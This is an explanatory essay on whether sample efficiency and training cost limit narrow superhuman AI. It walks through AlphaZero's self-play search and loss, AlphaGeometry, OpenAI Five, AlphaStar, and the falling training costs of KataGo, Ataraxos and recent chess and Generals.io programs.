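# Sample efficiency and training cost as limits on narrow superhuman AI systems

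## What it means to say that training cost is the limit

Since 2017, computer programs have played Go, a board game in which two players surround territory with stones, better than any professional. AlphaGo Zero, which the laboratory DeepMind built that year, reached this level by playing several million games against itself, which would take a person about 300 years. A person who takes the game seriously plays well after a few thousand games. The program becomes a much stronger player, but it needs roughly a thousand times as many games.

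Some people who work on machine learning conclude from this contrast that the methods work, and that the main obstacle to repeating the feat at other tasks is the cost of training. Others conclude that a learner which needs millions of games lacks something that people have.

### Terms

A narrow superhuman system beats the best people at one well-defined task but need not be able to do anything else. AlphaGo Zero, for example, plays Go but cannot play draughts. Like most such systems, it uses a neural network, a long calculation whose result depends on numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to improve the results.

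The architecture is the arrangement of the network's layers and connections. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filters across an image, while in a transformer, the design behind chatbots, any part of the input can influence any other. The learning algorithm is the whole procedure that turns samples into a trained system, including the rule for updating the weights, any reuse of old samples and any search through possible moves. So someone can think today's architectures are good enough but today's learning algorithms are not.

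A sample is one unit of experience used in training, such as a labelled image or a game position. A game of Go lasts roughly 200 moves, so a million games can also be counted as about 200 million positions. Sample efficiency is how few samples a learner needs to reach a given level of performance. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, studied no human games, so its sample efficiency is unlimited if only outside data is counted, but poor if the games it generated are included. Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, prefers the larger count. He writes that even if 100 games had been enough to learn the rules and the rest of the 40 million had taken place "in its head", the 40 million would still be an important fact about the system. He is surely right where cost is concerned, because someone pays for the computing in every game.

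### The claim

The strong form of the claim is that developers can train an ordinary network to outperform the best people at almost any single task, given a clear score and enough samples. On this view, they lack only the money and data to do this for one task after another.

AlphaGeometry, a system that proves theorems in plane geometry, prompted one of the plainer statements of this view. *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh et al., 2024) introduced the system and tested it on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. Few human proofs exist in a form that a machine can check, so the team generated its own. A program drew random figures, worked out what followed from them, and kept the results as about 100 million theorems with proofs. The team then trained a language model on these from scratch. For each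 new problem, a conventional deduction program with fixed rules lists the facts it can derive. When it gets stuck, the language model proposes an extra point or line, and the deduction program tries again. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, compared with 10 for the best earlier program and an average of 25.9 for human gold medallists.

The language model had 151 million weights, far fewer than a typical chatbot. One online commentator took the result as a further sign that search, guided by a network of about this size, can routinely match skills that take a person years to master. On this view, a reasonable number of specialised systems might cover the full range of human activity. Nobody had yet automated the work of formulating each task and training a system for it.

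Saying that training cost is the limit doesn't quite mean that only money is missing. Someone also has to formulate the task, which means finding a way to score it and a supply of samples. For geometry, someone had to think of a way to mass-produce theorems, and for many tasks nobody has thought of an equivalent.

AlphaGeometry is also a weaker example than it appears. It fell just short of the average gold medallist, who is not the best geometer alive, so it was not superhuman in the sense defined here. In 2025, Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues surpassed the average gold medallist with a successor, AlphaGeometry2. The original system solved 18 of the 30 problems without its language model, so of the fifteen problems it gained over the earlier record, eight came from hand-written rules and seven from the trained network. Later work that used only classical methods reached 21. *AlphaGeometry2*,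 an essay in the newsletter of the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, notes that the successor combines many highly specialised components and that its developers built it for olympiad geometry in particular. If these systems show what an ordinary network can do, then "ordinary network" has to include a good deal of custom engineering around the network.

The "one task after another" part of the claim has better support. According to *OpenAI's Answer to Gemini 3*, an issue of the machine-learning newsletter The Batch, a laboratory that wants a language model to do well in one programming language or niche of medicine may have to find or generate, then clean, a lot of data for that domain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *The data black hole at the center of AI*, estimates that each skill takes at least hundreds of human experts to write example answers and marking schemes. These systems are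 general, not narrow, but their developers still seem to pay for many of their abilities one domain at a time.

### Three questions in one

The claim runs together three questions, and the same task can get a yes to one and a no to another.

1. Can some setting of the weights do the task?
2. Will training find that setting?
3. Can anyone afford the training?

People who say that a neural network can learn anything often have the universal approximation theorem in mind. George Cybenko proved an early version in 1989, and other mathematicians soon widened it. The simplest case concerns a network with a single hidden layer of N units, which computes

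F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here x is the input as a list of numbers, σ is a fixed continuous function that is not a polynomial, and the a's, w's and b's are the weights. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded set of inputs, and any tolerance ε greater than zero, there is some N and some choice of weights for which F(x) differs from f(x) by less than ε at every input in the set.

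So suitable weights exist for a network of some size, but N may be far too large for the network to be built. A network that amounted to a lookup table, with one entry for every legal Go position, would satisfy the theorem, but there are about 2 × 10^170 such positions and perhaps 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. The theorem doesn't establish that suitable weights exist for a network small enough to build. It also assumes that f is known at every input, whereas a learner has to infer f from a finite number of samples. And it gives no reason to expect that small adjustments, starting from random weights, will lead to the right ones.

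Training can struggle to find a solution even when a model is large enough to represent it. One example is finding a route through a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some of them. A transformer can do this by extending the set of points reachable from a given point at each layer, so the number of points it can cover grows exponentially with the number of layers. Transformers learn this method on small graphs, but they have more and more trouble learning the task as the graphs get larger, and adding weights does not fix this. Self-play faces a similar problem with Nim, a matchstick game whose winning strategy is a short piece of arithmetic.

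The kind of sample can matter as much as the number of samples. AlphaStar, DeepMind's system for playing the strategy video game StarCraft II, could not learn the game from scratch by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by a score. It first had to imitate 971,000 games between people, according to *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI*. It then reached Grandmaster, the game's top rank, by playing against itself.

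One reason trial and error can stall like this, given in Patel's essay, is that it can reinforce a correct answer only if the learner sometimes produces one. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the first success takes 1/p attempts on average. With p at one in a thousand, that is a thousand attempts, which a computer may get through in seconds. With p at one in a trillion, the learner would find the answer eventually, but nobody will pay for that many attempts. In such cases, whether training finds the solution depends partly on what the attempts cost. Human examples help because they raise p before the trial and error begins.

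### The price of training

The price itself follows from a simple piece of accounting:

training cost = number of samples needed × (price of obtaining one sample + price of learning from it)

The number of samples needed is how many a given learning algorithm requires to reach a given level of performance, so a more sample-efficient algorithm needs fewer. The price of obtaining a sample might be a fraction of a cent to simulate a game position, a specialist's fee, or the cost of a laboratory experiment. The price of learning from a sample is the cost of the computing used to update the weights, including every repeat if the algorithm goes over the sample more than once. One-off expenses, such as writing a simulator, can be spread across all the samples and included in the price of obtaining each one.

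In an example with invented numbers, two tasks each take 10 million samples to learn, and learning from each sample costs 0.1 cents. The first task is a board game, and a computer generates each sample for another 0.1 cents. The second is a household chore, and each sample is a robot's attempt supervised by a person, which costs $2. The board game costs $20,000 to learn and the chore about $20 million, roughly a thousand times as much, although the two learners are equally sample-efficient.

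The two tasks also respond differently to progress:

| Invented scenario | Board game | Household chore |
|---|---|---|
| As described | $20,000 | about $20 million |
| Computing becomes ten times cheaper | $2,000 | about $20 million |
| A new algorithm needs a tenth of the samples but ten times the computing on each | $11,000 | about $2 million |

Cheaper computers barely reduce the cost of training the robot, because nearly all of that cost is for supervised attempts. The new algorithm cuts the robot's training cost by 90%, but the board game system's by less than half.

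Whether a training cost is affordable depends on what the trained system will earn. Patel thinks current training is wildly inefficient but grants that this need not matter commercially. A person who had to read every public code repository before becoming a competent programmer would not be worth teaching, but a developer can train a model that way once and spread the expense over billions of sessions.

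The accounting is true by definition, so it cannot be evidence for the claim that training cost is the limit. Any failure can be described as a shortage of funds. If no number of samples would be enough, the cost is infinite, and "too expensive" means only that the training does not work. The claim has content only if a finite number of samples would be enough and somebody could pay for them.

### Who disputes it

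Some critics, including Patel, hold that poor sample efficiency is a symptom of a missing learning algorithm. Patel thinks that people are on a different curve from current models, and that making the models larger will not move them onto it. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* he called robotics "an algorithms problem, not a hardware or data problem", because a person can learn to operate existing robots by remote control with very little training. The hardware is evidently good enough, so the fault must lie in the learning algorithm. *Unsolved research problems on the road to AGI* likewise treats data efficiency as an open research problem rather than an expense.

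Byrnes concedes that it is unfair to compare a teenager's 30 hours of driving lessons with a self-driving car's enormous training set, because the teenager also has years of other experience. But he argues that no existing general-purpose algorithm could learn to drive from 30 hours on the road, even after the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds with videos and books. If one could, he says, car companies would have taken that much easier route. His opponent in the exchange agreed that some ideas are missing, but gave a roughly 60% chance that a much larger version of an existing algorithm could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving. That version would need over a thousand times the memory of the computer in a current Tesla. So they could disagree about whether the lack of such a product is due to the algorithms or the budget.

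Patel's concession about cost applies to much of the work that narrow systems are built to do. If a task is common and developers can specify it in advance, he expects brute-force training to be worth the cost. His doubts are about work that keeps producing problems nobody could have trained for.

Other critics think that no affordable amount of training will be enough for some tasks, whatever the algorithm. They argue that nobody gets good at most things without practice, that AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things, and that in most cases better sample efficiency would not make up for this. They agree with the original claim that data is the problem, but doubt that money can readily buy it. In terms of the accounting, Patel and Byrnes think the problem is the number of samples, while these critics think it is the cost of obtaining each one. The trouble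 with large graphs suggests that, for some combinations of task and learning algorithm, no finite number of samples may be enough.

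## How self-play produces superhuman game players

Training samples for board games are easy to obtain because a computer can produce them without human help. The program plays both sides of a game, learns from the result and plays again, a method called self-play. AlphaZero, which DeepMind introduced in December 2017, learned chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess) this way, starting each time from random weights and the rules of the game.

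### The AlphaZero loop

AlphaZero's network takes a board position as input and gives two outputs. The first is a probability for each legal move, which serves as a suggestion for what to play. The second estimates the result for the player whose turn it is, on a scale from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win), with 0 for a draw. Both outputs are useless when the network's weights are random.

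Before each move, the program runs a tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. The tree begins with the current position and grows by one position at a time. In training, AlphaZero added 800 positions before each move and AlphaGo Zero added 1,600. Each addition, or simulation, has three steps:

1. Start at the current position and follow the highest-scoring move at each point in the tree, until the path reaches a position that the tree does not yet contain.
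2. Run the network on the new position to get move probabilities and an estimated result.
3. Pass the estimate back along the path and update the average for each move on it. A position that is good for one player is bad for the other, so the sign changes at every step.

Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, the paper that introduced AlphaGo Zero, gave the rule for scoring moves in step 1. In position s, the search follows the move a with the highest value of

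Q(s, a) + c_puct × P(s, a) × √(Σ_b N(s, b)) / (1 + N(s, a))

- Q(s, a) is the average estimate from the simulations that have gone through move a.
- P(s, a) is the probability that the network gave to move a.
- N(s, a) is the number of simulations that have gone through move a.
- Σ_b N(s, b) is the number that have gone through any move b from this position.
- c_puct is a constant that sets how widely the search explores.

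The Q term favours moves that have turned out well so far. The rest of the formula favours moves that the network suggested but the search has barely examined, and shrinks as visits to a move add up. If the network underrates a good move, the search tries it only a few times at first, but those tries raise its Q, so the search visits it more.

When the simulations are over, the program converts the visit counts into probabilities:

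π_a = N(s, a)^(1/τ) / Σ_b N(s, b)^(1/τ)

The temperature τ controls how much the program varies its play. At τ = 1, a move with half the visits is chosen with probability one half. As τ approaches 0, the program always picks the most visited move. During training, AlphaZero chose moves in proportion to their visits and added random noise to the network's move probabilities so that every move could be tried.

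Play continues in this way until the rules give a result z, which is 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss. Every position from the game then becomes a training example, made up of the position s, the search probabilities π and the result z from the viewpoint of the player to move. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, a measure of the network's error:

l = (z − v)² − Σ_a π_a log p_a + c‖θ‖²

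In the first term, v is the network's estimate of the result, so the term is large when the estimate is far off. In the second, p_a is the network's probability for move a, and the term is smallest when the network's probabilities match the search's. In the third, θ is all the network's weights, ‖θ‖² is the sum of their squares and c is a small constant. This term keeps the weights small, which makes it harder for the network to memorise its examples.

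The improved network guides the next search, and the cycle repeats. According to DeepMind (2017), each round makes the system a little stronger and the quality of its games a little higher.

The loop works only if the search picks better moves than the network would alone. Silver and colleagues measured AlphaGo Zero's strength on the Elo scale, where a lead of 200 points means winning about 75% of games. The trained network scored 3,055 when it played its top suggestion without the search, and 5,185 with it.

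### One position through a cycle

Suppose that a position has three legal moves, A, B and C, and that the network estimates its value at 0.1, a slight advantage for the player to move. After 100 simulations, with c_puct set to 1, the invented scores might look like this:

| Move | Network's probability P | Visits N | Average estimate Q | Exploration term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 70 | 0.05 | 0.085 | 0.135 |
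| B | 0.30 | 25 | 0.10 | 0.115 | 0.215 |
| C | 0.10 | 5 | −0.10 | 0.167 | 0.067 |

The next simulation goes through B, which has the highest total. The network gave A the highest probability, but it has rated the positions after B more highly. After all 800 simulations, A has 200 visits, B has 588 and C has 12, which gives search probabilities of 0.25, 0.735 and 0.015. The program plays B and wins the game, so z is 1.

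In training, the first term of the loss is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. The second is 1.05, and would fall to 0.64 if the network's probabilities matched the search's exactly. An update adjusts the weights to reduce both terms, so the network gives B a slightly higher probability and rates the position slightly higher. The change is small because the same weights must also work for every other position. When a similar position comes up again, the search examines B sooner and has more simulations left for the moves that follow it.

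### Why the data are cheap

The first condition is exact rules. The search must be able to compute the board position after any sequence of moves and try bad moves without consequences. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) lists all the knowledge of its games that AlphaZero started with: the rules, the grid layout of the board, the typical number of legal moves and a limit on the length of a game.

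A computer must also be able to apply the game's rules quickly. In chess, AlphaZero took 40 milliseconds to search for each training move, so a game of 80 moves took about three seconds. It played 44 million training games in nine hours on 5,000 tensor processing units (TPUs), Google's chips for neural networks. Each TPU produced roughly a thousand games an hour. A later model of TPU cost $8 an hour to rent, according to The Register (2019). Even at that price, each game would have cost less than a cent.

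Self-play also needs a result that doesn't depend on human judgment. In Go, human players agree on which stones are dead before they count the score, and their scoring rules are not well defined if they stop before settling their borders. Silver and colleagues therefore trained AlphaGo Zero with a version of the rules that a program can apply to any final position.

Finally, the opponent improves at the same pace as the learner. This keeps trial and error from stalling, because a Go player facing an equally strong opponent wins about half the time, whether both are beginners or masters. In AlphaGo Zero, a new version had to win more than 55% of 400 games against the best version so far before replacing it as the generator of training games. AlphaZero dropped this test and always used its latest weights.

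Self-play games can be expensive in total even when each one is cheap. AlphaZero used 5,000 TPUs to generate games and only 64, of a newer model, to update its weights. In the accounting above, obtaining the samples cost much more than learning from them. At $8 an hour each, the 5,000 TPUs would have cost $360,000 for the nine hours of chess training.

### How little each game teaches

A program makes about a hundred moves in winning a game of Go, and the result does not show which of them were good. Each result carries at most one bit of information, so the results of all 4.9 million games in AlphaGo Zero's first training run would fit in about 0.6 megabytes.

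*Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how the original AlphaGo team first trained a network to predict the winner from the positions in complete human games. Successive positions differ by a single stone but share one result, so the network memorised the results of whole games. Its mean squared error was 0.19 on the games it had trained on and 0.37 on new ones. The team then generated 30 million games by self-play and took one position from each, so each training sample required an entire game. The two errors were then almost equal, at 0.226 and 0.234.

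AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn more from each game because the search gives the network a training target for every move. But most of what the search adds comes from the network's own estimates of who is winning, which must themselves be learned. Near the end of a game, the search can reach finished positions and score them exactly. The network's estimates for earlier positions then have to improve gradually over many rounds of training.

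AlphaGo Zero mastered ladders only late in training, long after it could handle more sophisticated ideas. A ladder is a chain of captures that can run across the whole board, and it is one of the first things people learn in Go. A teacher can explain it in a minute, but the program had to work it out from games.

Some older programs learned from far fewer games but never became nearly as strong. Buchner (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning and Life Cycle Assessment for a Circular Economy*, treats the number of games AlphaZero needed as a problem of sample efficiency and contrasts AlphaZero with FUSc#, a chess program from the Free University of Berlin. FUSc# improved considerably after just 119 games. But it only tuned the numbers in a formula that people had written, and its rating peaked at about 2,000 Elo, the level of a good club player. Because FUSc# was so much weaker, the comparison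 doesn't show that it had the better learning algorithm.

### AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero

The original AlphaGo started from human play. Silver, Huang and colleagues trained one network to predict the moves of strong players, using 28.4 million positions from an online Go server. This took about three weeks on 50 graphics processors (GPUs). They then improved the network with a day of self-play on 50 GPUs. Training a second network to predict the winners of 30 million computer-generated games took another week on 50 GPUs. The total is about 1,450 GPU-days, or four GPU-years, excluding the computing used to generate those games.

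In October 2015, AlphaGo beat the European champion, Fan Hui, in all five games of a formal match. Fan Hui won two of the five faster, informal games he also played against it. He had chosen the time limits and agreed beforehand that only the formal games would decide the match.

A later version of AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, by four games to one in March 2016, and the program beat the champion Ke Jie in 2017. Plaat (2026) recalls in *Learning to Play* that specialists had expected such results to be at least ten years away. The largest test came in January 2017, when AlphaGo Master won all 60 of its online games against top professionals. Master had also started from human games, but it otherwise used much the same learning algorithm as AlphaGo Zero.

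The evidence for AlphaGo Zero is less direct, because its developers reported matches only against other programs. After three days of training and 4.9 million games, it beat the version that had defeated Lee Sedol by 100 games to 0, under the same time limits as the match in Seoul. A larger network, trained for 40 days on 29 million games, beat Master by 89 games to 11. Both opponents had already beaten the best human players, but they were closely related to AlphaGo Zero, and Go programs can share weaknesses that matches among them do not reveal. People later showed this by defeating strong programs with unusual play. Because ratings based on self-play alone come out unrealistically high, Silver and colleagues included the matches against Fan Hui and Lee Sedol in their calculations.

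DeepMind also trained AlphaGo Zero's network on human games to see what self-play added. The resulting player was better at first and remained better at predicting professionals' moves, but the self-taught player was beating it within 24 hours of training. Human games were not necessary for superhuman play in Go.

David Silver, who led the AlphaGo Zero project, says in Smithsonian Magazine's *Latest AI Teaches Itself to Play Go With No Human Help* that people associate machine learning with big data and huge amounts of computation, but that "algorithms matter much more". AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million training games in three days, while the previous version of AlphaGo played 30 million over several months. The new algorithm clearly reduced the number of games, but computing still mattered. At 0.4 seconds per move and 200 moves per game, a single machine would have needed about 12 years to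 play those 4.9 million games.

### AlphaZero

AlphaZero extended the method to games that suit its convolutional network less well. In Go, a pattern of stones means much the same thing anywhere on the board. In chess, pawns move in only one direction and a queen can cross the board in one move. Silver, Hubert and colleagues nevertheless kept the same network design and nearly the same settings for all three games. They trained a separate network for each game, with 700,000 updates of 4,096 positions each, and then played 100-game matches against the strongest available programs:

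| Game | Training games | Training time | Opponent | Result for AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 44 million | 9 hours | Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses |
| Shogi | 24 million | 12 hours | Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses |
| Go | 21 million | 34 hours | AlphaGo Zero (3-day version) | 60 wins, 40 losses |

There were again no human opponents, but this hardly matters in chess because conventional programs had been stronger than any person for years. A fairer complaint was that the match had handicapped Stockfish. ChessBase's *Inside the (deep) mind of AlphaZero* describes objections to the fixed minute per move, Stockfish's reportedly small memory, and AlphaZero's use of four TPUs, whose power was hard to compare with an ordinary computer's.

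A year later the team answered most of these objections with a bigger match, reported in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues). Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on the kind of hardware it used in computer championships. AlphaZero won 155 of 1,000 games and lost six. It also beat a newer version of Stockfish and one with a library of prepared openings. This later paper describes a longer, 13-day training run for Go and lists 16 TPUs for updating the weights, not 64.

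AlphaZero's skill at chess is therefore well tested. The same training procedure worked for three games, which supports the idea that developers can take on one task after another. But each network could play only its own game, and DeepMind acknowledged in *AlphaZero*, an account for general readers, that systems that master a skill often fail when the task changes slightly. Training costs have since fallen considerably, with systems such as KataGo for Go and Ataraxos for Stratego.

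### OpenAI Five

Video games are less suited to cheap self-play than board games are. In Dota 2, two teams of five players fight over a map that each side can only partly see. A game lasts about 45 minutes, and OpenAI's system, OpenAI Five, made roughly 20,000 decisions per game, compared with about 150 moves in a game of Go. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) describes how the company trained it.

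OpenAI Five used self-play without tree search or human games. It played 80% of its training games against its current version and the rest against older ones. A single result for 20,000 decisions would have been a very weak signal, so the team also rewarded events along the way, such as collecting resources. People who knew the game chose these rewards, and Berner and colleagues found them important for successful training. The simulator ran games at about half normal speed, and the team made up for this by running huge numbers of them at once.

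Training took 180 days, spread over ten months, and used up to 1,536 graphics processors to update the weights. The whole run required about 6.7 × 10²² arithmetic operations. OpenAI estimated the amount of play at around 45,000 years.

On April 13, 2019, OpenAI Five beat the reigning world champions, Team OG, by two games to none. They played a restricted form of Dota, in which players could choose from 17 characters instead of the usual 117 and could not use certain items that let one player control several units. Some of the system's decisions, including which items to buy, came from hand-written rules. Two games give opponents almost no time to adapt, so the claim of superhuman play should not rest on that match alone.

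OpenAI then let anyone play against OpenAI Five online for four days. The system played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4%. That figure includes 3,140 games that people abandoned, usually when they were losing. Without those games, it won 4,075 of 4,117, or 99.0%, and lost the other 42 to 29 different teams. This is much better evidence than the match with OG, although the average team played only two or three games and most teams were far weaker than champions.

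### AlphaStar

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) describes how AlphaStar first learned to imitate human games of StarCraft II, then trained in a league, a population of programs that played against one another. Some StarCraft strategies beat others in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, so a program that practises only against its latest self can forget how to beat older strategies. A league gives it a range of opponents to practise against.

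The first public version of AlphaStar appeared in January 2019. Its league ran for 14 days with 16 TPUs for each program, and each program trained on up to 200 years of play, bit-tech reported. The final version trained for 44 days on 384 TPUs, according to The Register. At the $8 per TPU-hour The Register quoted, that comes to about $3.2 million. One outside estimate puts the final version's self-play at 60,000 years.

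The final version played on the official game server, with the same maps and conditions as human players. DeepMind (2019) reported that it ranked above 99.8% of active players and reached Grandmaster level with all three of the game's races, the factions a player can control. The test covered 90 games with each race. The system was not superhuman in the sense used here, because some people still played better.

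### Would people beat these systems with practice?

One critic of the AlphaStar result argues that a short match favours the program. A professional who loses the first few games can study them and change tactics, while AlphaStar's weights stay fixed between training runs. The critic thinks a professional might therefore lose a five-game match but win a hundred-game match spread over a month. The critic adds that AlphaStar needs at least 2,500 times as much play as professionals to learn the game, so even a version that kept learning during the match would fall behind.

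The Register described AlphaStar as not very robust against unfamiliar tactics. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional known as MaNa, lost five games to the early version and then won one in January 2019. However, he won against a different program, which had to move its view around the map as a person does, and this restriction may have mattered more than anything he had learned. Some top players have also suggested that AlphaStar's results levelled off because the small group of Grandmasters played it repeatedly and worked out how to beat it.

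The size of the test makes that last suggestion doubtful. AlphaStar played ninety games with each race, against a field of about 200 Grandmasters in a region, so anyone had little chance to meet it often. It may simply have reached players who were better than it was. OpenAI Five had far more public exposure, and few teams beat it, although they had only four days to practise. A long series of games against a fixed AlphaStar would settle the question, but nobody has published one.

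The objection also assumes that developers leave the system alone while people study it. The developers could train it further on the new tactics, which would turn training from a one-off expense into a recurring one. Berner and colleagues faced a similar problem because the publisher of Dota 2 kept changing the game. They modified OpenAI Five more than twenty times and continued training from the existing weights each time. The last new version came out eight days before the match with OG, too late to retrain from scratch.

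## How far the cost of training superhuman players has fallen

Most of the computing behind the first superhuman Go programs was unnecessary. In 2019, Facebook published ELF OpenGo, a copy of AlphaZero for Go that had trained on 2,000 GPUs for about two weeks. The same year, David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street trained a slightly stronger program, KataGo, on about 27 GPUs of the same model in 19 days. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2020) gives the totals as about 74 GPU-years for ELF OpenGo and 1.4 for KataGo, a roughly fiftyfold reduction.

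Like AlphaZero, KataGo started from random play and used no human games. The evidence that it was superhuman is indirect. Wang, Gleave and colleagues report in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that ELF OpenGo had won all 20 games against four of the world's top 30 professionals. KataGo then won 239 of 400 games against ELF OpenGo when both programs searched 1,600 positions before each move. By Wu's rough estimate, KataGo was already superhuman after 7.5 days and 2.5 million games.

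KataGo's full run took 4.2 million games, a fifth of the 21 million that AlphaZero played for Go but only slightly fewer than the 4.9 million in AlphaGo Zero's three-day run. At least half of KataGo's games were on smaller boards. A large part of the reduction in computation must have come from using less of it per game.

### How KataGo saved computing

AlphaZero's network learns from self-play to judge who is winning and to suggest moves. It needs many finished games to learn who is winning, because each game has only one result. Learning which moves to suggest also requires large searches, because a small search mostly repeats the network's own suggestions.

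KataGo mixed full and fast searches in its training games. On a random quarter of its turns it searched 600 positions, and later 1,000. On the rest it searched only 100, and later 200, to finish the game quickly. Only the turns with full searches became training examples. At the later settings it searched an average of 400 positions per turn, so the same amount of computing produced 2.5 times as many games as searching 1,000 positions on every turn would have, but 37.5% fewer training examples.

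Self-play also has to try moves that the network underrates. AlphaZero relies on random noise for this, but a good move that looks bad at first may still get one visit and no more. KataGo therefore sets a minimum number of visits for any move that the search has tried at all:

√(2 × P(s, a) × Σ_b N(s, b))

The symbols mean the same as in AlphaZero's search rule, except that P(s, a) here includes the noise. After 1,000 visits, a move with a probability of 1% must have received at least five of them. Most such moves are bad, and AlphaZero's network would learn to imitate the visits wasted on them. KataGo subtracts these visits from the training target unless the search would have made them anyway.

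Another saving comes from learning more from each game. In Go, the winner is the player who controls more of the board, so KataGo's network also predicts the final score and who will own each of the 361 points. Suppose a player loses because of a mistake in one corner. The result alone doesn't show where the mistake was, but the ownership prediction will be wrong in that corner and right elsewhere. The network also predicts the opponent's next move, which gives it more to learn from the same positions.

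Global pooling changes the network itself. Convolutional filters are small, so information takes many layers to cross the board. At several places in the network, KataGo calculates the average and maximum of some features across the whole board and adds the results to the features at every point on the board. Whole-board information matters in Go because ko, a rule against repeating a position, can make a fight in one corner depend on threats in another.

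Finally, KataGo's network receives some facts about Go that AlphaZero's had to learn, such as which stones an opponent could capture in a ladder.

Wu tested each saving by leaving it out of a two-day training run and estimating how much longer training would then take to reach the same strength:

| Omitted from KataGo | Kind of change | Training time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Mixed fast and full searches | how it generates games | 1.37 times |
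| Forced visits and their removal from the target | search and training target | 1.25 times |
| Global pooling | architecture | 1.60 times |
| Prediction of the opponent's reply | training target | 1.30 times |
| Prediction of ownership and score | training target | 1.65 times |
| Go-specific inputs and shortcuts | prior knowledge | 1.55 times |

Global pooling is the only substantial architectural change. The extra predictions add small outputs, but they help by giving the network more feedback. If the factors are independent, architecture accounts for a factor of 1.6 and everything else for about 5.7.

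The six factors multiply to about 9, well short of 50. Wu suspects that short runs understate the gains, since several were still growing after two days, and attributes some of the remainder to better engineering. KataGo also began with a small network and switched to larger ones as it improved. The smallest needs about 4% as much arithmetic per position as the largest, so the early games took much less computation.

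### Stratego

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces in one of over 10³³ possible ways, and the opponent learns a piece's identity only when it fights. DeepMind's DeepNash, which appeared in 2022, trained on 5.5 billion games using 1,024 TPU nodes. It did well against online opponents, but at the 2023 world championship it lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2026) describes a much cheaper program, Ataraxos. In 2025 it beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player in history, by 15 wins to 1 with 4 draws. The games took place over three weeks, which gave Niemeijer some of the preparation time that critics of short matches ask for. He knew that Ataraxos would not adapt to him, and he received $100 for each win.

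The main training run used 16 H100s, a recent Nvidia GPU, for a week, or 2,688 GPU-hours. Training a separate network to predict the opponent's hidden pieces took four days on 4 H100s, or 384 GPU-hours, which brings the total to 3,072. Sokota and colleagues put the cost at under $8,000 at 2025 prices, or less than about $2.60 per GPU-hour.

Ataraxos's developers estimate that training DeepNash would have cost between $3 million and $4.5 million at 2025 prices. The estimate relies on a DeepNash developer's recollection that training took two to three months. They calculate that the computing for Ataraxos's training cost about 1/500 as much and that it took about 1/30 as many games. Each game therefore cost about 1/17 as much, partly because of newer chips.

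A better learning algorithm produced a Stratego player that surpassed the best people for less than the price of a used car. DeepMind spent hundreds of times as much on DeepNash, which was a weaker player. DeepNash might have surpassed the best people with enough further training, but the comparison counts against the view that only money is missing.

### Generals.io and chess

Generals.io is an online strategy game in which two players expand their armies across a grid and try to capture each other's base. Each player sees only the squares near their own territory, and a turn lasts half a second. Straka, Lisý and Schmid trained a program for seven days on four H200s, a later version of the H100 (*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). The program used no human games, and its only reward signal was whether it won or lost.

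The program ranked first in all ten weekly standings during two months on the public server. It beat the two strongest human players 189 games to 67 and 32 to 18. The first result is unusually good evidence because that player had 256 games to find weaknesses in a program whose weights never changed.

*Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) describes a chess system trained in 2.5 days on eight RTX 4070 SUPER gaming GPUs. It played 3.25 million training games, compared with AlphaZero's 44 million, and renting the computer cost $43.20. With 100,000 positions searched per move, it reached a rating of about 3,250. The highest classical rating any person has held is just under 2,900.

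Braun estimated that rating from games against limited versions of Stockfish 13, not against people, so it may not be comparable with human ratings. It is high enough that the system is probably superhuman with this much search, but it is some 400 points below the top of the Stockfish scale. The system reached a lower level than AlphaZero, so it did not reproduce AlphaZero's result at a fraction of the price.

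| System | Year | Hardware | GPU-days | Training games | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELF OpenGo | 2019 | 2,000 V100s | about 27,000 | — | 20–0 against top professionals |
| KataGo, first main run | 2019 | about 27 V100s | 513 | 4.2 million | 239 wins in 400 games against ELF OpenGo |
| DeepNash (Stratego) | 2022 | 1,024 TPU nodes | 60,000–90,000 node-days | 5.5 billion | below the best players |
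| Ataraxos (Stratego) | 2025 | 16 H100s, then 4 | 128 | 163 million | 15 wins, 1 loss and 4 draws against Niemeijer |
| Generals.io program | 2026 | 4 H200s | 28 | perhaps 55 million | 189–67 and 32–18 against the top two players |
| Braun's chess system | 2026 | 8 RTX 4070 SUPERs | 20 | 3.25 million | about 3,250 on a Stockfish-based scale |

The number of Generals.io games is an estimate from about 40 billion turns of training and an average game of 730 turns.

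GPU-days are comparable only between the first two rows, because those training runs used the same processor. Wang and colleagues timed several GPUs at generating Go games and estimated that one A100, the model between the V100 and the H100, is equivalent to about three V100s. The games also differ in difficulty, so the table does not measure a steady rate of progress. But it shows that a university group or even one person can now afford work that once needed a large company.

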